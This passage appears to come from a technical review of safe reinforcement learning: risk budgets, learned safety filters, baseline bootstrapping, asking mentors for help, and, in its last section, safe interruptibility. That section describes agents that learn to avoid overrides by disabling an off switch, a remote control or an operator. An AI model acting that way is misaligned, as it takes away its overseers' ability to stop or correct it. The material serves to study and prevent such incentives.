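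Some safety rules depend on past events. In the video game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG adds a small record of progress to the state, such as the number of steps since the pick-up, so the policies can take the rule into account.

### Spending a risk budget

The allowances must add up to no more than a total budget ε. With a budget of 1 per cent and 100 steps, each step could get 0.01 per cent. If there is no last step, the allowances must shrink, for example

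εₜ = 6ε / [ π² (t + 1)² ].

This gives about 0.6 per cent to the first step and 0.15 per cent to the second, but only 0.00006 per cent to the hundredth, so the agent has to become ever more cautious.

Each time the task policy acts, it adds a risk of at most εₜ up to its next action, because the fallback policy controls the steps in between. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the task policy is, since these added risks total at most ε.

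Goodall and Belardinelli state that the agent's total risk of failure is at most ε, but their proof leaves out the risk before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε is 1 per cent over ten steps. The fallback policy has to handle the first step, with an unavoidable risk of 0.99 per cent. The task policy then takes nine actions that each add 0.09 per cent, just below the per-step limit of 0.1 per cent. The total is about 1.8 per cent. A safe bound is ε plus the fallback policy's own risk from the starting state.

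Equal allowances are also wasteful, because many steps need almost none. RECREG can instead keep a running balance of the allowance that remains. If an action has a 0.01 per cent chance of immediate failure and a 0.2 per cent chance of later failure, the algorithm subtracts only the 0.01 per cent, because it will check the later steps when it reaches them.

### The safety-aware update

RECREG changes the target for updating the task values. The target is the usual r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) for an action that passes the risk test, and 0 for any other action. Goodall and Belardinelli call this rule a *safety-aware Bellman operator* and prove that repeated updates converge to the best values available under the action restrictions.

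In the earlier parcel example, the short cut would be worth 0 whether the reward for stopping was 0 or 7, so the robot would take the long way for a reward of 6. There is no penalty to tune, and the agent gains nothing by provoking the fallback. If the estimate for the short cut started at 10, each rejection would pull it towards 0, so an untried action would not keep a high initial value.

The proof requires rewards that are never negative. If every safe action had a negative value, a rejected action worth 0 would look best. One of the paper's test tasks subtracts 1 from the agent's reward each time it downloads data at the faster rate, so the proof covers that task only if the rewards are first shifted upwards.

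### Three levels of knowledge

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the algorithm obtains its risk estimates.

| Mode | What engineers must know | How the algorithm estimates risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The safety rule and all transition probabilities | Calculates it before training | From the first training step |
| Model-based | The safety rule | Counts observed transitions and builds a model from them | With high probability, after enough visits to every action in every state |
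| Model-free | The safety rule | Learns a table of risks directly | In the limit of endless training |

All three guarantees assume that the fallback policy is good enough in the starting states. They also assume that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps. The second assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop before a wall, but a test that covers only the next 20 steps will miss an inevitable failure at step 50.

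The model-based mode requires an enormous number of visits. In a small version of Pac-Man with 8,124 states, the researchers looked 20 steps ahead and aimed for a 99 per cent chance of staying safe over 100 steps. With equal allowances, even before its constant and logarithmic factors are included, the formula gives more than 300 trillion visits to every action in every state, and many of those visits would be failures.

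Pac-Man gets a reward of 1 for reaching the food and has to avoid a ghost for the whole episode. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no safety method | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.978 | 89.1% |
| CPO | 0.485 | 97.3% |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.912 | 89.4% |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.063 | 98.4% |
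| RECREG, exact | 0.995 | 99.7% |

With exact knowledge, the agent was safe and almost always got the food. Without it, both the model-free and model-based versions of RECREG missed the safety target. The model-free version did no better than the Lagrangian method, and the model-based version hardly ever reached the food. On smaller tasks, both versions usually met or came close to their targets.

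### RECREG with a learned simulator

For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on the predictions. Before each action, the system simulates 512 possible futures, 30 or 50 steps long, and counts the failures.

The agent may take the action if the estimated risk is at most 1 per cent. A Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances for each step add up to far more than 100 per cent, and the budget theorem guarantees nothing. A meaningful budget would require much smaller risks at each step, which 512 samples could not reliably detect.

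RECREG still did well in Seaquest. It broke the 30-step surfacing rule about once every 4,000 steps, compared with about once every 560 for ordinary DreamerV3. Its return was also slightly higher, at 2,700 compared with 2,440, though this difference is within the variation between runs.

In a harder navigation task, RECREG cut the violation rate from 0.188 to 0.021, but the return fell from 20.6 to 7.9. An older shielding method by the same researchers performed almost identically on this task, so it is unclear whether the newer design is better outside small problems.

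### Learning a filter for a humanoid

FAITH, the method by Zhang and colleagues that trains a network to imitate a projection, also learns its safety critic and fallback policy while the task policy trains. The critic estimates the worst harm that will occur at any future moment, instead of adding up costs. Harm is positive inside a forbidden area and negative outside it. The critic's target is

(1 − γ) × current harm + γ × max{ current harm, estimated worst harm from the next state }.

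Discounting still causes errors here. If harm stays at −1 until an unavoidable failure, when it becomes +1, the estimate with n steps to go is −1 + 2γⁿ. For γ = 0.9, this is negative when failure is seven or more steps away, so the filter would treat a doomed state as safe. For γ = 0.99, the same happens at 69 or more steps. In practice, harm often rises gradually, so the critic's estimate becomes positive earlier.

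The task policy receives only the ordinary task reward and learns with the filter active. The fallback policy mainly helps train the critic by supplying a low-harm action for the next state. After training, the robot needs only the task policy and the filter.

In the walking test, a simulated humanoid had to follow speed commands without any part of its body entering a forbidden area. It succeeded in 80.4 per cent of 4,096 trials without a filter and in 99.95 per cent with FAITH, which kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return.

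The simplified filter that adjusted only walking speed and direction performed nearly as well as FAITH. At one setting it had the same safety rate as FAITH and a return of 2,182, compared with FAITH's 2,365. At a more lenient setting its return was 2,362 and its safety rate was 99.71 per cent, which means about 12 failures instead of 2. The policy used with the simplified filter had trained without it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FAITH's advantage came from learning the filter.

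In the push test, FAITH was slightly safer than the best simplified filter but had a lower return, 80 compared with about 116, because its robot gave up its balance more readily. In trials where every method failed, FAITH's robot entered the forbidden area least deeply, by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the simplified filters and 0.253 without a filter. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but reported no success rates for it.

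### Protection before the critic has learned

At the start of training, a safety critic's estimates are arbitrary. FAITH's filter at first leaves actions almost unchanged, and the safety editor also starts untrained. Both methods therefore need a simulator or some other protection during early training. Recovery RL starts with recorded data, which helps only if the data cover the dangers the agent will meet. RECREG's exact mode avoids the problem by requiring a complete model.

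Conservative safety critics are designed to overestimate the risk of actions for which they have little data. If a proposed action's estimated risk is too high, the agent draws another. This should reduce early failures, but a critic with no data still cannot distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

A hand-designed fallback can protect the agent starting with its first step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) begins with several simple fallbacks, each of which can keep the agent safe within a small region, and then trains another to widen the area the agent can explore. At every step, the algorithm simulates all the fallbacks for a fixed time. A state counts as recoverable if at least one fallback stays safe throughout and ends in a trusted region. A badly trained fallback fails this test, so it does no harm but doesn't widen the area either.

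Rabiee and Safari tested the method on a simulated pendulum, where holding it about 46 degrees from upright earned the highest reward. That position was outside the area the two hand-designed fallbacks could protect. After 100 episodes, the learned fallback had extended the protected area to include it. The agent earned more reward than an agent with only the two original fallbacks, and neither had a safety violation during training. The method requires the machine's equations of motion, and a pendulum, with only two state variables, is much simpler than a humanoid.

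### Learning with a filter that keeps changing

The perfect-filter theorem requires a fixed filter, but a learned filter changes as its critic improves, which can make old records of proposed actions wrong. Suppose a robot proposes +0.9, the filter reduces it to +0.5, and the robot moves 0.5 metres. If the filter later reduces the same proposal to +0.3, the record "proposed +0.9, moved 0.5 metres" no longer describes what would happen. The record "drove +0.5, moved 0.5 metres" stays correct because it stores the executed action.

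The safety editor avoids outdated records because its critics evaluate executed actions. FAITH trains its task policy with PPO, which uses only recent experience, and holds the filter fixed during each policy update. Its critic and filter can still learn from old data, because those records also describe executed actions.

RECREG's proof relies on the filter eventually no longer changing. Once the risk estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm classifies every action correctly, and the task values converge as they would with a fixed filter. Until then, if the filter wrongly rejects an action, that action's value stays low even after the risk estimate improves, and recovers only if the agent tries the action again.

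Freezing the task policy while the filter changes is a poor solution. In FAITH's simulated driving task, training the policy without the filter's effect on its actions cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0. It also lowered the safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent, perhaps because the policy kept proposing unsafe actions that filled the critic's data. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that engineers who start with a trained task policy should let it keep learning alongside the editor.

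### When the failures stop

A fallback that works well prevents the failures its critic learns from. Once our robot has stopped falling, new experience gradually replaces the old falls in a limited memory. The critic may then forget those falls, and its estimates near the ledge may drift until the filter lets the robot fall again. Yu and colleagues saw violation rates occasionally oscillate around the target and suggested forgetting as one possible reason.

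FAITH keeps a large store of past experience, including unsafe and near-unsafe steps. During some training episodes, the fallback policy takes control at random moments, so that the critic learns from the results of the actions it has to evaluate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the experience from these takeovers with more from the filtered task policy, safety in the moving-point task fell from 100 to 84 per cent on average, with large differences between runs. In the driving task it fell to 97.7 per cent. This shows that practising with the fallback helps, but the researchers did not separately test whether keeping old failures helps.

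A model can simulate failures for training without the machine actually failing. Rabiee and Safari's algorithm stores the simulated paths of its fallbacks, including paths that would end in failure, and trains the new fallback on them. DreamerV3 can also simulate failures, but it learns to predict them from experience, so its predictions may become unreliable for dangers the agent has not met for a long time.

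RECREG uses tables, which avoids forgetting, but its convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An effective fallback prevents this for dangerous actions. If the algorithm wrongly judges a dangerous action to be safe, the agent will eventually take it, and the resulting failure will correct the estimate. But the fallback will keep blocking a safe action that was misjudged as dangerous, so the agent may never collect the evidence needed to correct the error.

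## How can an algorithm fall back when it does not yet know what is dangerous?

An algorithm can fall back whenever it lacks evidence, even before it has recognised a danger. Where it has little data, it can copy a policy that engineers already trust or ask a human to act. In theory, such an agent can become nearly as safe as its helper while asking for help less and less often. But the proofs require a safe helper and a sound measure of what the agent doesn't know, and large neural networks do not have such a measure built in.

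### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can get. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in chooses a first with probability q. It falls into the trap with probability q in the second environment and 1 − q in the first, so in one of them the risk is at least 50 per cent. No learning rule can avoid this risk, because the first action alone can trap the agent.

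The usual measure of such losses is *regret*, the gap between what the agent earns and what a reference policy, usually the best one, would have earned. Most proofs that regret per step shrinks to zero assume that the environment either has no traps or resets after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms that rely on resets and explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

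*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. An agent in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from there. Such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. It can never rule out that trying some sequence of actions once more would bring the maximum reward forever, so it has to keep trying everything. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no such permanent reward.

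An agent that must avoid traps therefore needs outside knowledge, such as a trusted policy with a record of its results or a helper who acts on request.

### Copying a trusted policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use a trusted policy. Their method, SPIBB, learns from a fixed set of records and never acts in the environment during training. The fallback policy is the *baseline policy*, a known and acceptable way of acting that also collected the data. The trigger is a count:

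1. The algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state.
2. If an action has fewer than N observations in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it.
3. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-observed action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose our parcel robot can take the long way, which always earns a reward of 6, or a short cut, which earns 9 but sends it off the ledge on 5 per cent of trips, for a reward of −100. The short cut is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 on average. The baseline policy takes the short cut on 5 per cent of trips, and the engineers have records of 200 trips, 10 of them by the short cut. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of those 10 trips ended in a fall. If none did, an ordinary learner would value the short cut at 9 and take it every time.

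With N = 100, SPIBB keeps the short cut at 5 per cent of trips and assigns the other 95 per cent to the long way, so the policy doesn't change. After 2,000 trips, the short cut has about 100 observations. Its estimated value is then usually below 6, so SPIBB drops it, which raises the average return from 5.88 to 6. But there is a 12 per cent chance that the records contain two falls or fewer, which would make the short cut look better than the long way. With 500 observations, the chance of a misleading record is below 1 per cent.

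The count also enters the learning rule. Laroche and colleagues give an example with four actions, two of them with too few observations.

| Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline probability | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary Q-learning would value this state at 4, the highest estimate, even though that estimate is based on little data. SPIBB values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3. An unreliable estimate can therefore raise the values of earlier states only in proportion to how often the baseline takes that action.

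The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's:

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √{ (2/N) × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) } − estimated improvement

Here V is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated improvement is how much better the new policy does than the baseline in a model built from the data. Engineers can choose N freely, whereas earlier guarantees required enough data on every action in every state.

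In practice the formula requires far too much data. One test task was a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, a maximum return of 1 and γ = 0.95. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, the first term is about 128, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of every action the policy is free to change.

SPIBB still worked well on the grid when Laroche and colleagues repeated the training on 100,000 random datasets. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1 per cent of runs did very badly, sometimes even with large datasets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice. A variant of SPIBB that can lower but not raise the probability of a poorly observed action has no formal guarantee, but it stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent of runs.

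Two later papers relaxed the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a limit on policy change that tightens as uncertainty grows. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) showed that a guarantee is still possible when engineers must estimate the baseline from the data, for example when the records come from human decisions.

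SPIBB protects only against doing worse than the baseline, so it can preserve the baseline's mistakes. It also never collects the missing data about unfamiliar actions, so an agent that learns while acting needs another way to find out about them.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can hand any step to an advisor, who then acts in its place. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

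1. It draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would never take that action under any of the remaining hypotheses.
3. If there is such a hypothesis, the agent delegates the step and observes what the advisor does. Otherwise it acts itself.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off.

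Suppose our robot knows that one side of the platform has a ledge and the other has parcels, but not which side is which. It draws the hypothesis "ledge on the left" and plans to drive right. But the ledge could still be on the right, in which case the advisor would never drive that way, so the robot delegates to the advisor. The advisor drives right, which rules out a ledge there, and the robot no longer needs help to tell the two sides apart.

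The theorem describes how regret and the number of delegations grow as the agent plans further ahead. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. Total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on total regret becomes 1,000 times larger, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

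The key assumption is that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action. The advisor can otherwise perform poorly, and the agent can learn to outperform it. However, the regret bound is useful only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, five actions and an advisor who picks the best action 10 per cent of the time, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 only after hundreds of billions of steps, even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1.

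### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a much wider range of environments, including ones whose rules change over time. Their agent assigns a probability to each of an infinite list of possible world-models. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across these models.

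Suppose the long way has a value of 0.5 in every model. The short cut has a value of 0.9 in a model with 70 per cent probability, 0.6 in one with 27 per cent, and 0 in one with 3 per cent. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, because their combined probability is 97 per cent. The short cut's worst case is then 0.6, so the agent takes it. With β = 0.98, the agent also has to consider the third model, which lowers the short cut's worst case to 0, so it takes the long way.

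To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one world-model and one model of its mentor from its beliefs. The mentor acts if the value it would achieve in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if every option has a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent is the first to cause it is at most

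(1 − β) / w,

where w is the agent's initial probability for one particular world-model. That model matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the model, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0.

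This covers catastrophes nobody has thought to describe, provided a computer could detect them within set limits on time and memory. But the agent must be extremely cautious. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β = 0.99999999. The agent also avoids harmless new events until the mentor has caused them.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The results also give no rate of progress, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

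### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that observes a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, without calculating probabilities for whole world-models. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances, but its goal is to maximise their product over the whole run.

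Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The agent has to guess in situations unlike any the mentor has handled, and small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per step has less than a 0.01 per cent chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps.

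The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also requires *local generalisation*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds little risk:

added risk ≤ L × distance between the two situations,

where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.5 per metre, using advice from a spot 2 centimetres away adds at most 1 percentage point.

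The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and whenever the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

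How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T steps, the main term in the upper bound on the share of requests is T^(−1/(4n + 2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Limit on requests over a million steps | Steps until the limit falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 2 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

A real agent might ask much less often, but the theorem does not promise it.

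The 2024 result compares the agent and mentor in the situations the agent meets, so an agent could do well on this measure after putting itself in a hopeless position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by comparing the reward the agent earns with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. The setting has infinitely many states and no resets. Under similar assumptions, the average difference in reward and the rate of asking for help both approach zero. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, this one does not show that the agent can outperform a poor mentor.

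### Leaning on a safe controller

The helper can be a controller instead of a person. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) addresses tasks like choosing drug doses for a new patient. A controller uses a rough model, built from other patients' records, to plan doses that stay within safety limits. The paper's method, RL-AR, blends the controller's action with a learning agent's, much as Cao and colleagues do. The weight on the controller's action, β, varies by state.

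If the controller's suggested dose is 2 units, the agent's is 6 and β is 0.9, the patient gets 2.4 units. (This β is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's.) At first, β is close to 1 in every state. A small network then adjusts it to maximise the critic's estimate of the return, so control shifts to the agent wherever its actions have a higher estimated return.

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR in four simulated safety-critical environments. RL-AR stayed safe throughout training, even when parameters in the controller's model were wrong by more than 60 per cent. Its final returns were competitive with those of standard algorithms that ignore safety.

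The theory gives less assurance. RL-AR relies on frequently visited states having more influence on the updates, rather than measuring how familiar each state is. But because a neural network computes β, those updates can also lower β in states the agent has never visited. Tian and colleagues state a limit on how far the blend's return can differ from the controller's, which shrinks to zero as β in the current state approaches 1. This limit cannot be right as stated, because the return also depends on β in later states. If β is 1 now and 0 at the next step, the agent will have full control at that step. A valid limit would have to use the lowest β in any state the agent might reach.

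### Shields that learn from incoming data

A shield normally needs to know in advance how likely each outcome is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates these probabilities while the agent trains. Engineers specify which outcomes are possible, and the algorithm counts how often each one occurs. It uses the counts to calculate a range for each probability, and it builds a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

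Suppose a move has led to a slip in 10 of 100 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious formula used in one version of the method, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 24 per cent for the true risk. If the limit is 20 per cent, a *robust* shield, which uses the highest risk in the interval, blocks the move. After 40 slips in 400 attempts, the interval narrows to 3 to 17 per cent, and the shield allows the move. An *optimistic* shield, which uses the lowest risk in the interval, would allow it in both cases.

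Like RECREG, a robust shield can keep blocking a safe move because it lacks data. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5 per cent of steps. Without this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But the exception leaves about five actions in a 100-step episode unprotected, so the method suits only tasks where some failures during training are tolerable.

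In one environment, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the trained policy earned 30.4 but was unsafe in 99 per cent of episodes. With a learned shield, it earned 8.3 and was unsafe in 3.9 per cent. With a shield given the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5 per cent. Not having the true probabilities therefore reduced the return by more than half. In most environments, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield given the true probabilities.

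Being more cautious did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route it had found early, because the agent had more data on that route and the estimated range of its risk was narrower. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9 per cent of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent when it was updated every 2,000.

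### How the assumptions hold up

A mentor's small risks add up over a long run. A mentor with a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe per step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and the theorem by Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent is especially sensitive to the advisor's mistakes. If the advisor takes a risky action once and no catastrophe follows, the agent permanently discards every hypothesis in which the advisor would never take that action, and the true hypothesis may be among them.

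However, the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if a machine begins it. A mentor who chooses the actions can therefore be safer than a supervisor who watches and intervenes. The algorithm must still hand control to the mentor before failure becomes unavoidable.

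Whether similar situations carry similar risks depends partly on how the mentor behaves, and a cautious mentor's advice is safer to reuse. Suppose the mentor always drives to the edge of the platform. If it starts 0.50 metres from the edge, it drives half a metre. Copying that drive from 0.49 metres away is fatal, so no value of L is large enough. If the mentor always stops 10 centimetres short, copying its drive from 1 centimetre closer is harmless.

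Uncertainty is hardest to measure with large neural networks. Counts stop working because a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues instead counted nearby states as partial observations of the current one. Their method beat the baseline on average, while an ordinary deep Q-learning agent did worse than the baseline. They measured distance by position and velocity, which made sense for that task. Pixel differences would be a less reliable measure for camera images, because a small warning light changes only a few pixels but may completely change the risk.

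Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector of unusual inputs could replace their distance measure. Their guarantee would then hold only if the detector's scores reflected differences in risk. A network's internal features might reflect these differences better than pixels do, but training can make the features omit a detail that has not mattered so far. The features also change as the network learns, so a situation that once counted as unfamiliar may later count as familiar without any new advice from the mentor.

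The methods of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter require explicit probabilities for competing hypotheses, which a standard neural network doesn't provide. Engineers can instead train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If that data includes no wet floors, the networks may all predict that a robot will stop in time on one, in which case the robot won't ask for help.

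## Will the agent learn to avoid being overridden?

An agent may learn to avoid being overridden, depending on its learning rule. Some algorithms learn as though nobody will override them, so they gain nothing by preventing overrides. Others take overrides into account and learn to avoid them whenever doing so increases their reward, whether by braking earlier or by disabling an off switch. Neither kind suits every purpose. In small tests, the algorithms that left an off switch alone also damaged themselves, and those that avoided the damage disabled the switch. The theory is less complete for neural networks, but standard policy gradient methods seem to take overrides into account.

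### Useful and dangerous ways to avoid an override

Suppose our parcel robot has to pass a gate, where a person with a remote control stops it on half its trips to let people cross. At the gate, driving on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, heading for the gate from one step away is worth 4.5, whereas it would be worth 9 if nobody ever stopped the robot.

Now suppose the robot has an alternative worth 6. An agent that takes the stops into account will choose it. This is what the engineers want if the alternative is a longer route away from people, but it is dangerous if the alternative is to press a button that disables the remote control and then drive through the gate. Both are worth 6, so the learner's values do not distinguish between them. An override penalty strengthens the incentive in both cases because it lowers the value of heading for the gate. A penalty of 2 per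 stop would lower it to 3.6.

An agent can learn to avoid being overridden without knowing what the stop button is for. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent can discover by trial and error that locking a door or disabling the operator makes its trials longer and so earns more reward. The paper proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button. The agent keeps earning simulated reward there, so it has nothing to gain from preventing the stop.

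An agent can also avoid overrides by giving up on the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied a simulated lander with a supervisor who stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. When trained with an existing method that rewards only avoiding stops, the lander never went near the ground. Only the best policy avoids all stops if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but many useless policies also avoid them if the supervisor forbids just one bad action. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise departures from an earlier policy that can already do part of the task. This improved performance most clearly when the supervisor's stops were rare or gave little information.

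### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so it gets a reward of 0. If we ignore the time spent going out, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The engineers wanted it to carry boxes in whenever it could, but interrupting it changed what it learned.

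Orseau and Armstrong treat such a rescue as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment:

executed policy = θ I(s) × fallback policy + (1 − θ I(s)) × agent's policy

Here I(s) is the probability that the trigger fires in state s, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any trigger and any fallback policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without overrides. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will override it again, so it neither avoids nor seeks overrides.

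"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions do not teach it to avoid or seek them. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks this property but gains it with a small change to its update. The paper also proves a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run that agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being shut down.

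Like RECREG's convergence proof, these proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which an effective fallback prevents. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some overrides. In one of their schedules,

θ = 1 − c / √n,

where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores 10 per cent of overrides on its hundredth visit and 1 per cent on its ten-thousandth. If the trigger fires on every visit, the agent ignores about 200 overrides in the first 10,000. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one at a ledge. A supervisor who intervenes on only half the visits, like the one at our gate, already leaves room for exploration.

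### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to other learning rules and other kinds of override. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* is an ordinary environment plus a function

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. When we masked the robot's unsafe move at the ledge, for example, the virtual policy gave +1 a probability of 40 per cent and the empirical policy gave it 0.

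The function can describe a safety filter, a human supervisor, a faulty motor or random exploration. It can also depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor could test the agent in a simulator or inspect its neural network before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid overrides. It can steer towards states where overrides are less likely, for instance by hiding or by disabling a switch. Or it can change its policy to prevent the override, for instance by proposing only actions that the filter accepts. They call the incentives for both *adversarial*, although the second includes the harmless adaptation engineers hope for when they train an agent with a filter.

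### Why the update rule matters

Three of the algorithms they studied differ only in how they value the next state. Each one updates its estimate for the executed action a in state s, moving it towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), as before
- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the machine executes next

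The robot gets a reward of 0 for the step that takes it to the gate, so Q-learning's target for that step is 0.9 × 10 = 9 on every trip. If the person stops the robot, the algorithm records that stopping is worth 0, but the best action at the gate is still to drive on. Virtual Sarsa's target is also 9, apart from exploration, because the agent's own policy would drive on. Empirical Sarsa's target is 9 on half the trips and 0 on the others, an average of 4.5.

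Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore head for the gate, which they value at 9, over the alternative, which they value at 6. They earn only 4.5 at the gate, 1.5 less than the alternative would have given them, because they ignore the stops. Empirical Sarsa takes the alternative, whether that is the longer route or the button. However, it still values driving on at the gate at 10, because it learns that value only from trips on which the robot did drive on. It takes into account overrides of its future actions, but not an override of the action it is choosing now.

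Virtual Sarsa uses the changed update that Orseau and Armstrong proposed. Like ordinary Sarsa, it is usually classed as on-policy, so the division between on-policy and off-policy algorithms doesn't predict which ones ignore overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores them depends on the objective it satisfies at the end of training, and Langlois and Everitt analyse four such objectives.

| Objective | Assumption about later actions | Example | Steers away from overrides? | Changes its proposals to avoid them? |
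|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None, since it only compares total returns | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
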